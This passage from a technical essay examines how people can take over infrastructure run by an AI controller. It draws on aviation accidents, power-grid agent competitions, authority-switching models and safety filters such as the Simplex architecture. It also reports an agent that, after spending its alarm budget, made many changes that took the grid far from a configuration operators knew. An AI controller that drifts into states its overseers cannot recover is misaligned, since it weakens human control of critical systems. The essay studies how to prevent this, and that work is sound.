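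According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a news article on the official French findings, the aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly safely within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting. Neither copilot had training in flying it by hand at high altitude. This is strong evidence that people who take over without warning, practice or a clear picture of what is happening can make a recoverable state unrecoverable, but weak evidence that automation creates states people can't take over.

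In the accident, the autopilot disconnected because it had lost reliable airspeed data, which the pilots also needed to understand the situation. The same problem could easily occur in infrastructure. If an AI controller stopped because its sensors disagreed, operators would take over a system whose readings they couldn't trust. They would need an independent measurement, or an action that is safe whichever reading is right, because a smooth transfer wouldn't make the readings reliable.

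### Where aircraft differ from infrastructure

Infrastructure operators can often freeze a system's setpoints for a while as they investigate, whereas pilots can't stop an aircraft in the air. The Texas dispatch procedures rely on freezing setpoints. A water plant may have stored water to supply while operators work out the right chemical dose. These systems can give people far longer than the 24 seconds on the American Eagle flight. But grids can also fail quickly. Italy lost its connections to the rest of Europe 12 seconds after the San Bernardino line tripped, and by then only automatic devices could have helped.

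Pilots also feel the motion of the aircraft, which can mislead them in cloud. Control-room operators have no such sensations, and they can phone colleagues elsewhere. But they depend entirely on instruments, and may have nothing like the 747's control wheel, which showed all of the autopilot's corrections in one place.

Investigators study the three flights because their handovers went wrong, so the flights also can't show how often that happens. Autopilots routinely disconnect without an accident. A fair estimate for infrastructure would need records of uneventful handovers as well as failures.

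### Testing advance warnings on a simulated grid

If an abrupt handover is dangerous, the AI controller could warn operators before it fails. The L2RPN organisers built a competition around this idea in 2021. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how agents ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks. At any five-minute step, an agent could raise an alarm and name one of three areas where it predicted trouble. An opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. Good alarms were worth 30% of an agent's score, and running the grid cheaply without a blackout was worth the other 70%.

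Constant alarms would be useless to a busy operator, so each alarm used one unit of an attention budget. The budget grew by 1.5 units a day when the agent raised no alarms, up to a maximum of three. An agent that had used its last unit therefore had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm.

The ideal warning came 35 minutes before a failure. Marot and colleagues chose this figure to give an operator time to study the problem and make an informed decision. An alarm in the last 10 minutes came too late to count, and one more than an hour ahead was too vague. The published scores for valid alarms fit the formula

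score = 100 × (1 − ((m − 35)/25)²) × F

where m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure. F is 1 if the agent named the right area and about 0.67 if it didn't. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the square, but the results fit only with it.) A week without a failure earned 100 points, and a failure without a valid alarm cost 200.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures, and the runner-up in four of its eight. Judging by the scores, eight of these nine warnings named the wrong area. An operator who trusted them would have had enough time but might have spent it studying the wrong part of the grid.

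In six of the seven failures without a valid warning, the best alarm came only 10 minutes before the blackout, often just after the opponent had disconnected a heavily used high-voltage line. An agent can predict a gradual deterioration, but it can't know that a line is about to fail. After a sudden outage, the warning may come too late, so the grid already has to be in a state that people could handle when the outage happens.

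The seventh case shows another weakness of warnings. The runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure and had no budget for another. It then made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its reference topology, the standard arrangement that operators know. Marot and colleagues thought the agent had lost track of where it was going. An operator who had begun studying the grid when the alarm was raised would have been analysing a configuration that no longer existed. For a warning to be useful, there may need to be a limit on what the AI controller can change afterwards.

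The winner got through the same episode with four well-chosen actions. It failed later that week, about an hour and a half before the end, but gave a valid warning 20 minutes ahead. It planned up to four steps ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily. It raised 0.78 alarms a day, compared with 0.63 for the winner, and lacked the budget for an alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

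Better control can make problems harder to warn about. Marot and colleagues tested a simple rule that raised an alarm whenever one power line was out of service and another was overloaded. They ran it on 24 month-long scenarios, both with an agent that did nothing and with an expert program that actively managed the grid.

| Alarm rule | Valid warnings, agent that did nothing | Valid warnings, expert program |
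|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Same rule, plus simulated loss of further lines | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

When nobody acts, an overload is a good predictor of grid failure. The expert program could fix many overloads, so treating them as a sign of failure often raised false alarms and used up the attention budget. The remaining failures were complicated ones that the program couldn't fix, and they were harder to predict. The simulated outages improved warnings much more for the agent that did nothing than for the expert program.

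No operators took part in the competition, so it couldn't show whether 35 minutes is enough for an operator to take over, or what people would do in that time. After an outage, the time to act on a heavily loaded line can be much shorter. To test a handover, the organisers would have to stop the agent after its warning and give an operator the grid in the configuration the agent had left it in.

### Models of when control should pass to people

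Even after an alarm, it may be better for the operator not to take over, because people may perform worse than the machine and switching has drawbacks. Two papers from August 2026 work out when a switch is worthwhile. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models a system that either a person or a machine controls at each step, with both trying to minimize the same total cost.

Suppose the machine is in control, and let D be the expected future cost if it stays in control minus the expected future cost if the person takes over. A person who tries to override the machine pays a cost h for the effort of switching attention and succeeds with probability p. On average the attempt saves p × D, so it is worthwhile if

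D ≥ h/p

The machine can also agree to hand over, which makes the transfer certain but adds a cost a. Agreement is better than an override if the cost it avoids is greater than a:

(1 − p) × D > a

Under these conditions, overriding the machine is never the best choice if p is below h/(h + a). With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, that threshold is 0.6.

| Chance that an override succeeds | Leave the machine in control | Override it | Agree on a handover |
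|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | D up to 0.50 | never | D above 0.50 |
| 0.7 | D below 0.43 | D from 0.43 to 0.67 | D above 0.67 |
| 0.9 | D below 0.33 | D from 0.33 to 2.0 | D above 2.0 |

The first row corrects the published rule, which would recommend an agreed handover once D exceeded 0.33. At a D of 0.4, this would mean incurring 0.5 in switching costs to save 0.4. The error arises because the proof doesn't compare an agreed handover with leaving the machine in control, and it affects only cases where p is below the threshold.

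The companion paper, Banik and Hovakimyan's *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), uses the same equations but interprets p as how likely the person is to intervene at all. It suggests estimating p from past behaviour. If p is low, designers could alert the person or make switching easier. This is sensible advice for a control room, where an operator's formal right to override the AI controller has little effect if the operator rarely uses it.

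Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone descending to a target height over three seconds. The total penalty was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated human always had control and 45.6 when the machine did. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives much larger figures that don't match its results table. A simpler rule that gave the human control whenever the drone was too far from its target did worst, at 55.3. In *Flip-Team*, switching control of a simulated lane-keeping car made the worst-case penalty about 19% lower than leaving the machine in control throughout. Leaving the human in control throughout already made it almost 18% lower, so switching added little.

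These results depend on a very capable simulated person. The human in both papers is a mathematical controller that reacts to every deviation according to a fixed formula and corrects it faster than the machine does. Taking over requires some effort from this person but doesn't make them slower or confused. They understand the situation immediately, and they perform as well after a long period of monitoring as they would if they had been in control all along. The out-of-the-loop problem therefore appears as a one-time penalty for taking over, whereas on the China Airlines flight it led the captain to make the wrong control movements.

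The models also have no physical limits, so a line can't trip and an aircraft can't hit the ground. A late takeover only increases the penalty. Every penalty grows with the square of the deviation from target. If the deviation doubles, the benefit of human control and the penalty for switching both quadruple, so the decision stays the same. With several variables, the decision can depend on which of them are off target, but still not on how far. For someone taking over a grid close to its limits, the size of the deviation is one of the most important facts.

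A version for infrastructure would need hard limits and a simulated operator. The operator would have to respond after a delay and perform worse in an unfamiliar configuration or after a long time out of the loop. Only experiments with real operators could provide realistic values for these effects. Banik and Hovakimyan included no human subjects and left such tests to future work.

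## Getting back to a configuration operators know

After taking over a rearranged grid, operators will usually want to return it to its reference topology, which they have studied and have plans for. Even if the present state and the reference topology are both safe, there may be no safe way to get from one to the other. Operators change a grid one switching action at a time. Each action moves power onto other lines, and any of the states in between can overload a line or make the grid unstable.

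### Why the order of steps matters

Suppose a city uses 400 MW. Lines A and B bring in power from the same place and share it equally when they connect to the same busbar, but line A can carry only 100 MW and line B 200 MW. An AI controller has split the city's substation to make better use of line B. Line A now supplies 90 MW of the city's demand by itself, while line B (190 MW) and a local power plant (120 MW) together supply the rest. Both lines are within their limits.

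If the operators rejoined the substation now, the two lines would share the 280 MW that the plant doesn't supply. Line A would carry 140 MW, 40% over its limit. The operators should first raise the plant's output to 210 MW, which takes nine minutes at 10 MW a minute, and then rejoin the substation. Each line would then carry 95 MW.

Operators could lose line A if they rejoined the substation before raising the plant's output. If line A heats up like the stylized line with a 15-minute time constant, it would reach its temperature limit about three and a half minutes after they rejoined the substation, even if the plant began raising its output at once. The plant would need eight minutes to bring the flow on line A down to 100 MW.

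Sometimes neither order works. Suppose that while the substation is split, another line overloads if the plant produces more than 180 MW. The reference topology needs at least 200 MW from the plant, so no level of output is safe in both configurations. The operators would need a third configuration, perhaps with another line temporarily opened or closed, in which the plant could safely go from 180 to 200 MW.

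*Network Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) gives an example of this dilemma, in which switching first and changing generator output first both break thermal limits. Its solution is a longer plan that alternates between the two. Each step is a single action, so someone can confirm the result before ordering the next. Software that only searches for the cheapest configuration doesn't plan the steps to reach it.

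In *Optimal Topology Transition*, Han, Hill and Song (2022) proposed searching for the best route between two configurations and showed how to choose the new configuration and the route to it together. An AI controller could use the same approach to check for a safe way back before it leaves the reference topology, although that route might stop being safe as demand changes.

### Why planned routes used to matter less

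In their 2026 monograph, Han and colleagues explain why engineers have largely overlooked this problem. Grid companies rarely rearranged their networks in the past. Local distribution networks, for example, typically went days, weeks or months between changes. Operators could therefore wait for a time when almost any order of switching would work, and a slight, brief breach of a limit might be acceptable. Power also flowed in regular patterns, for which operators had prepared both the new configuration and the steps to reach it.

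Frequent switching by an AI controller would remove most of these advantages. Wind and solar power make flows more varied, and Han and colleagues expect grids to switch more often to exploit this. The set of safe routes may then change from hour to hour. A crew that took over would be less likely to have a plan prepared for the current configuration.

Each switching action also disturbs the grid, even if every line stays within its thermal limit. Generators swing against one another before settling, and a sudden change in a generator's load can strain its shaft. Operators can usually avoid instability by letting the grid settle between actions, so working slowly often helps if no line is about to overheat. Inverters, which connect solar farms and batteries to the grid, complicate this because they can make some kinds of instability last tens of seconds.

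### Measuring how bumpy a transition is

Han and colleagues measure how rough a transition is with a score they call bumpiness:

bumpiness = boundedness + volatility + transients

The first two terms describe the values at which the grid settles after each step. Boundedness penalizes values outside the range between the start and end values, and volatility penalizes unnecessary movement. Suppose a voltage starts at 1.00 times its normal value and should end at 1.02. A route that settles at 1.01 on the way scores zero on both terms. A route that settles at 1.04 overshoots by 0.02, which the measure squares, and moves the voltage by a total of 0.06 when 0.02 would have been enough. The third term adds up the swings after each switching action, counting both their size and duration.

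They tested the measure on a simulated grid with nine connection points, where the transition required opening two lines and closing two others. The score covered one voltage and one angle that shows how far one generator is out of step with another. All four routes in the table use the same four switching actions.

| Route | Order of switching | Bumpiness | Part due to swings |
|---|---|---|---|
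| Best order, with other equipment adjusted between actions | Open 8–9, close 5–6, close 5–7, open 7–9 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Same order, no adjustments | Open 8–9, close 5–6, close 5–7, open 7–9 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Order chosen without considering swings | Close 5–7, open 7–9, open 8–9, close 5–6 | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| Worst order that stays within limits | Open 7–9, close 5–6, open 8–9, close 5–7 | 10.6 | 9.51 |

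The worst route was almost ten times as bumpy as the best one without adjustments, but both kept the grid within its operating limits, so an operator who checked only those limits could have chosen either. Choosing a good order made far more difference than the adjustments, which then halved the bumpiness score. This is encouraging for people taking over, because they can follow a good order by hand if somebody has worked it out.

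The adjustments would be harder to do by hand. Before each switching action, the software changed the voltage settings of generators, the output of batteries and the way inverters respond to disturbances, and at the end it reset everything. The whole sequence took less than a minute. Operators who needed two minutes for each switching action would take at least eight minutes for the switching alone. The method also assumes that demand and the output of other power plants stay constant during the transition, which is less realistic for a slow manual transition than for a one-minute one.

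Han and colleagues warn that finding a good transition can be harder than finding the target configuration. Nine connection points are also very few compared with a national grid. Like the simulator, the route-planning software would have to keep working without the AI controller.

### Agents that return to the reference topology

Several L2RPN agents already return automatically to the reference topology, in which no substation is split. Van der Sar and colleagues found nine agents that go back when loading on the most heavily loaded line falls below a threshold, which ranges from 0.8 to 0.95 of the line's limit. The agents usually simulate the possible reversions first and pick the one that leaves the lowest maximum loading. One agent also waits a minimum time between reversions so that it doesn't keep switching back and forth.

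Van der Sar and colleagues tested this rule on the 14-substation grid with different thresholds in training and in use. The ranges in the table cover all the thresholds they tried, in scenarios without attacks.

| Rule in training | Rule in use | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 78.6% |
| No | Yes | 77.6% to 78.4% |
| Yes | No | 34.0% to 54.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 77.2% to 88.8% |

The best combination raised the completion rate from 78.6% to 88.8%, but it was the best of nine, so part of the gain may be luck. In a stronger agent that combined several improvements, removing the rule lowered the completion rate only from 94.0% to 91.2%. Adding the rule to an agent trained without it made almost no difference. But the results give little reason to think that returning to a familiar configuration makes an agent perform worse.

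In the third row, agents trained with the rule did much worse without it, probably because they had learned to rely on the rule to undo their changes. If the part of an AI controller that restores the reference topology failed while the rest kept running, the grid could end up worse off than if the controller had never had that part.

The rule also didn't stop agents from moving far from the reference topology. With and without it, the largest departure in the attack-free tests averaged five of the 14 substations. The rule might reduce how long the grid stays that far away, but van der Sar and colleagues didn't report this. That time matters a lot for takeover because it affects which configuration operators are likely to inherit.

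Under attack, the best combination raised the share of time steps survived from 5.74% to 6.46%, which is about five more hours in a four-week scenario. The largest departure fell from 4.6 substations to 3.6. As in the other tests under attack, no agent completed a scenario.

*Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence about a grid that loses lines. The study tested agents on a larger L2RPN grid, where an opponent disconnected lines, using 24 scenarios and 30 random seeds. The rule-based agent's score improved in two stages on the L2RPN scale, which goes up to 100.

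| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 38.44 |
| With actions chosen to withstand the loss of a line | 41.88 |
| With those actions and a return to the reference topology | 48.90 |

About two thirds of the 27% total gain came when the return to the reference topology was added. That rule was not tested without the N-1 actions, so it might have helped less by itself. A learned agent with both improvements scored 49.12, not significantly better than the rule-based agent.

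An agent that returns to the reference topology too readily can end up switching back and forth. In one simulated July week, the improved rule-based agent did this repeatedly. Lehna and colleagues call this unstable behaviour "not ideal for a real substation" and suggest that the loading was hovering around the level at which the agent acts. The agent moved away from the reference topology when a line's loading exceeded 0.9 and considered returning when the highest loading was below 0.8. The gap between these thresholds won't prevent the cycle if a change lowers the loading from 0.91 to 0.79 and undoing it raises the loading back to 0.91. Simulating just one step ahead could still prevent it, but only if the agent rejects reversions that would make it act again.

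### Calm grids and emergencies

These results suggest that owners can keep AI operation close to what operators know without giving up much performance. But the agents return to a configuration operators know only when the grid is calm enough, and people may have to take over when it isn't.

In the example with the split substation, line B has a loading of 0.95, so none of the nine agents would try to go back. If they simulated going back, they would find that line A would overload. An AI controller that failed at this point would leave the operators with a configuration that was too risky to undo under its own rule. Failures may also be more likely at such times, because unusual conditions can strain the grid and cause the controller to make errors.

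Operators could wait for demand to fall. One agent in van der Sar and colleagues' survey returns to the reference topology only between 3 and 6 a.m., when the grid tends to be more stable. Operators who took over at 6 p.m. and waited for that window would have to run an unfamiliar grid for at least nine hours. Waiting is reasonable if they can keep the grid N-1 secure in the meantime. The agent's rule would still have helped them by undoing earlier changes during calm periods, leaving them one or two split substations instead of a day's accumulated changes.

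A test could hand control to a person or a simple fallback program at random moments and during emergencies, and measure how often they reach the reference topology without an overload. That would be a much better measure of whether takeover is possible than the number of scenarios the agent completed.

### Libraries of other safe configurations

It may be enough for operators to reach a configuration they understand and can sustain, even if it isn't the reference topology. The more such configurations there are, the more likely it is that operators can reach one safely. Having several also helps when a line outage makes the reference topology unavailable.

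In *HUGO*, Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2024) built a library of such target topologies for the 118-substation L2RPN grid. They ran a rule-based agent through many scenarios, counted how long it left the grid in each configuration without needing to act, and kept the 500 most frequent. When the highest loading was between 0.85 and 0.95, their new agent simulated moving to each configuration in the library and looked for one that would bring the loading below 0.85. Above 0.95, it went back to choosing individual switching actions.

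The library raised the average score from 37.13 to 41.26 and the median survival time from 988 to 1,232 five-minute steps, or from about 3.4 to 4.3 days out of a week. An agent without the library that also began acting at 0.85 scored only 33.07, so acting earlier doesn't explain the improvement.

No crew could memorize 500 configurations, but operators might only need to study the most common ones and prepare a route back from each. The agent's 50 most-used configurations mostly differed from the reference topology at only one or two substations, and none differed at more than four. Planners would have to choose configurations that people can run easily, because Lehna and colleagues selected theirs for how long the agent stayed in them.

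The simulator may exaggerate the benefit of staying close to the reference topology. It ends a scenario if the power flow calculation finds no solution, which sometimes happens when the grid is far from its original configuration. A failed calculation can mean that the real grid would have collapsed, but it can also be a purely numerical problem.

The agent also had to reach some configurations in several steps. It simulated the combined result and then made the changes one at a time, choosing the order by their predicted effect on loading at the next step. This is simpler than planning the whole sequence, but it could fail if the only safe sequence began with a step that looked worse.

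### Amazon's outage of October 2025

In the AWS outage, engineers had to correct a major database's address records by hand after the conventional automation that updates them failed. According to AWS, one copy of the updating program was running unusually late and replaced a current plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the database. This left the records in an inconsistent state that blocked further automatic updates.

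Restoring the addresses returned the database to normal but not the services that depended on it.

| Pacific time, 19–20 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database became unreachable |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers traced the problem to its address records |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes brought back key internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finished restoring the records, and the system that manages physical servers became overloaded |
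| 5:28 a.m. | That system recovered, but a backlog of network settings began to delay new virtual machines |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turned off an automatic function that was removing healthy capacity |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings were arriving on time again |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers could launch virtual machines normally |

The missing recovery procedure was for the overloaded server management system. Limiting new work there while restarts cleared the queues made the next step safe, just as raising the power plant's output did before rejoining the substation.

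Each stage of the recovery created a problem for the next. Once new virtual machines could start, some went into service before their network settings arrived. Automatic health checks alternately failed and passed, so equipment that distributes customers' traffic was repeatedly taken out of service and put back. The extra checks overloaded the checking system, which then removed more capacity. Engineers had to disable this automatic removal to make progress, and they turned it back on at 2:09 p.m.

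AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 p.m., while Amazon said in a shorter statement that all services were back to normal by 3:01 p.m. However, AWS did not finish restoring some customers' data warehouses until 4:05 a.m. the next day.

People could recover from this state without a prepared procedure partly because they had time. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, so a failed attempt to restart the management system would have prolonged the outage without breaking what still worked. Operators of an overloaded grid, by contrast, may have only minutes, and a wrong step can disconnect another line.

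AWS disabled the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also said it would limit how much capacity the health checks could remove and would slow incoming work when queues grew long. It began building tests of how the server management system recovers, to add to its existing tests of large-scale operation.

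## Keeping AI operation within states people can take over

One way to make takeover easier is to have the AI controller return the system to its reference topology in calm periods. A stricter design would always keep the system in states from which operators could recover it. Engineers would have to estimate what operators can do and how fast, determine which states operators could recover the system from, block any action that would take it outside those states, and withdraw the AI controller while recovery is still possible.

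Control engineers have known how to block actions and switch controllers for more than twenty years. But their designs usually hand control to a simple program that reacts at once, which a person can't do.

### The Simplex architecture

In the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the computer scientist Lui Sha set out one of the best-known designs, the Simplex architecture. It combines a high-performance controller with a highly reliable one, so that the system gains the features of the first while keeping the safety of the second (Crenshaw, 2008).

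In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of two programs that sort a list, one fast but too complex to prove correct and the other slow but proven. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then confirms that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one runs instead, so the list always comes out sorted.

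With a physical process, there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex checks where the command would leave the system instead. As *Certified Control* (2021) describes it, the designers mark out a safe region and, inside it, a smaller recovery region from which the simple controller can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The system then runs in a loop:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
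2. A decision module predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If that state is in the recovery region, the command goes ahead, even if nobody can say whether it is a good one.
4. If it isn't, the decision module rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller performs well over a wide range of conditions, and its simpler secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the older 747. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary one could fly it stably.

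This approach suits AI because nobody has to understand the main controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the safety mechanism gets no harder to verify as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when the main controller changes. An owner could retrain an AI controller every month and keep the same safety analysis, as long as the plant and the fallback stayed the same.

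However, the guarantee holds only if the simple fallback controller and the decision module both run in every control cycle, according to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017). Sha adds that faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part. Operators don't meet either condition well, because they don't act in every cycle and months of watching an AI controller can leave them with a poor picture of the system.

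Sha lists human operators among the components that nobody can verify. In one of Sha's examples, a patient controls their own morphine pump, and the architecture has to protect the patient from their own mistakes. In the argument about takeover, people are instead the dependable fallback.

A May 2016 incident shows how much a fast fallback matters. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could act that late because it reacts almost instantly. A person who needed ten seconds to respond would have had to start taking over at about the moment the dive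 began.

### Checking one recovery plan at a time

Simplex needs a recovery region, but nobody can calculate every recoverable state of a national grid in real time. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three methods that avoid this calculation. A safety filter is software that checks each action a controller proposes and changes or blocks the unsafe ones. These filters simulate whether a backup policy, a recovery plan prepared in advance, would work from the state the controller is about to create.

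A state passes if the plan would keep the system within its limits for a set time and bring it to a condition that the plan can then maintain. This test is stricter than the definition of the human-recoverable set, which allows any plan that operators could carry out. The filter will therefore block some states that operators could recover from with a different plan. But it only has to simulate one plan, which is possible even for a large system. If the simulation is accurate, the plan would work from every state that passes.

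Suppose the AI controller wants to raise the loading on the stylized line from the heating example to 0.88. The filter simulates that action, then the loss of the AI controller at the same time as an outage that adds 0.30 to the line's loading, and then the recovery plan. The line would reach its temperature limit in just under seven minutes. If the fallback is a controller that needs one minute, the plan works and the filter allows the action. If it is a crew that needs ten minutes, the plan fails and the AI controller has to find another way to supply the power.

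The three methods assume the backup will start at different times, which matters a lot for takeover. Model predictive shielding simulates the controller's action until the next check, followed by the backup. Gatekeeper simulates many switching times and picks the latest one at which the backup would still work. Kim and colleagues present this as an improvement because it overrides the main controller less often.

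Gatekeeper can approve a state from which the backup would fail now but would succeed in five minutes, once the main controller has finished a manoeuvre. This could be a serious weakness when people need to take over. For example, an optimizer that briefly overloads a line could pass the test, even though the recovery plan might not work if the optimizer crashed halfway through.

A filter for takeover has to assume that the AI controller could fail at any moment, so the plan must work from every state the system passes through. The third method, the backup control barrier function, keeps the system in states where the plan works. Model predictive shielding nearly does this, leaving only the time between checks uncovered. That gap is negligible if the checks are a second apart but could matter if they are five minutes apart, like the steps in L2RPN.

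### When the fallback is a person with a delay

During the delay before operators act, the system keeps running on the setpoints and breaker positions that the AI controller left behind. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) deals with this kind of delay in machines such as cars with adaptive cruise control. If a command takes effect only after a delay, the controller has to predict the state at the end of the delay and choose a command that is safe in that state. For a handover, a filter therefore has to simulate the system running on the AI controller's last settings for as long as operators need to act, and only then start the recovery plan.

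A common version of Simplex allows for delay by shrinking the recovery region. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), designers base the reduction on the fastest rate at which the state can change and the length of a control step. Suppose the flow on a line can rise by at most 1% of its limit per minute. A controller that acts every five seconds needs to stay about 0.1% below the limit, while operators who need ten minutes to act would have to stay 10% below it.

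People's response times also vary far more than a computer's. Kiss and colleagues add margin near the boundary of the safe set to allow for an uncertain delay. The table shows how much this might matter on the stylized line, with a time constant of 15 minutes and the same outage.

| Time operators need (minutes) | Highest loading they could recover from |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 0.80 |
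| 20 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.73 |

If half of a crew's responses take longer than 10 minutes, a filter that allowed a loading of 0.84 would leave them too little time in about half of such emergencies. If only one response in 20 takes longer than 20 minutes, a limit of 0.77 would be much safer. The filter should therefore use the slow end of the crew's range of response times instead of their typical time.

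Operators may also choose a different plan from the one the filter assumes. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021), a paper on robots that work near people, treats a state as recoverable only if the robot's backup action keeps both the robot and the person safe, whichever action the person takes from a given set. For a control room, the set could include every first step that a competent operator might reasonably try. The Swiss operators in 2003 first tried to reconnect a line, so a filter that assumed they would immediately phone Rome would have been too optimistic.

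Nobody has a formula for which states a control-room crew can take over. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) notes that formal methods mostly use fixed models of people, or models of how people ought to behave. It proposes learning a model of the actual person and using it to check whether a given level of automation is safe with them. The limits on the AI's operation could then differ between an experienced crew and a new one, but this would need a lot of data about how each crew behaves in emergencies, which are rare.

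Sometimes operators would need more time to take over than any useful margin can give them. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, a robot whose operator isn't ready needs a way to wait safely, and an alert alone does not establish safety. For a grid or cooling plant, the equivalent would be a fallback controller that holds the system steady until the operators are ready.

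### Deciding when to withdraw the AI controller

An AI controller can hand over to people before it gets into trouble if something detects the danger early enough. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a method in which a robot requests human help when its situation is novel or risky. It treats a situation as novel when several versions of its policy produce conflicting actions. It measures risk as the estimated chance of failing at its task, not the chance of physical harm. A low chance of task failure also doesn't ensure that people can take over, since a grid controller could serve every customer while making a later takeover impossible.

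*Leave no Trace* (2017) comes closer to what takeover requires. It trains one policy to do a task and a second policy to return the robot to where it started. The second policy checks every action before the robot takes it. If it estimates that the robot would be unlikely to return afterward, it blocks the action and takes over. For infrastructure, the second policy would have to represent the operators.

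But a learned estimate of what is recoverable can be wrong. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested this method and several others in simulated environments with traps that a robot couldn't escape. As the traps grew, every method without outside resets got caught more often while learning. When the researchers made the traps escapable and changed nothing else, none of the robots got stuck. They also tried a shield that intervened before a robot reached a trap. It accurately predicted which states were recoverable, but it mostly prevented failures only when the robot could still steer clear.

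That is a good reason to block actions early instead of relying on a timely withdrawal. A planned withdrawal also requires the AI controller to keep working while people prepare, and if it crashes, operators have to take over the system in whatever state it is in.

*Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposes predicting when an automated car will need its driver, so that the driver gets more notice. Control rooms could give operators similar notice of predictable difficulties, such as a storm or scheduled maintenance.

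Designers also have to decide when the AI controller may resume control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the simple controller in charge for a minimum time, so that the system settles before the complex controller takes over again. In a control room, a similar rule would also spare operators from repeated handovers, each requiring them to work out the system's state again.

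### A safety shield on a simulated grid

Researchers have tried filters on power grids, but these are simpler than the ones takeover would need. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, combined a learned policy with a shield on a simulated grid. At each step, the policy could do nothing or disconnect one line. The shield simulated the next step and vetoed any action that would push a line above 98% of its limit, leaving the grid as it was.

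Malik tested the system on a 14-substation grid with forced line outages, in runs of up to 200 steps. The controllers included a single learned policy and a two-level version that chose broader goals first.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Single policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
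| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled how long the single policy survived, but lines still went well over their limits. This was probably because the shield's fallback was to do nothing, which doesn't help once an outage has overloaded a line. A filter needs a fallback that fixes the problem. The two-level policy needed so few vetoes that most of its success probably came from the policy itself.

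These numbers may be unreliable because the paper still contains placeholder text and some of its figures are inconsistent. On a larger grid, even the single policy without a shield survived all 200 steps.

The shield's test is also much weaker than a test of whether people could take over. It checks line limits one step ahead, so it would allow a grid with every line at 97% of its limit, where people might not have time to recover after an outage. To test for takeover, it would have to simulate losing the AI controller, then an outage, then the operators' delayed response. Malik lists longer predictions and studies with real operators as future work.

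### Penalties for cutting off earlier states

AI safety researchers have also tried to build this kind of caution into an agent's objective. Their concern is side effects, such as a robot that breaks a vase because the shortest route goes through it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

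total reward = task reward − β × deviation

The number β sets how much side effects matter. The deviation compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues measure it with relative reachability:

deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is the reachability of state s from state x. In the simplest case it equals γ^N, where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to s and γ is a number slightly below 1. It is 0 if s can't be reached from x. An action that cuts off many states, such as pushing a box into a corner, receives a larger penalty than one that cuts off a few.

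This comes close to measuring whether people can take over. In the baseline, the agent does nothing, which is equivalent to switching it off for one step. To catch delayed effects, the method also simulates what would happen if the agent then stayed inactive, much as a handover filter would.

But the formula calculates reachability for the agent's best policy, which operators may not be able to carry out. Suppose one step is a minute and γ is 0.99. An AI controller has rearranged a grid and could restore the reference topology in two minutes, so its reachability has fallen only from 1 to 0.98. Operators who needed 40 minutes would have a reachability of 0.67. If a line tripped after 15 minutes and made the return impossible, their reachability would be 0. An agent could therefore put the grid in a state that people couldn't take over and lose almost no reachability. Designers could fix the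 formula by considering only policies that operators could follow, but they would need the same model of operators that the filter requires.

Three other features would need changing for infrastructure:

- The measure gives every state equal weight. On a 14-substation grid with 23 million possible configurations, losing access to the reference topology alone would barely register. Krakovna and colleagues describe a more general formula with adjustable weights, which designers could use to give most of the weight to configurations that operators know.
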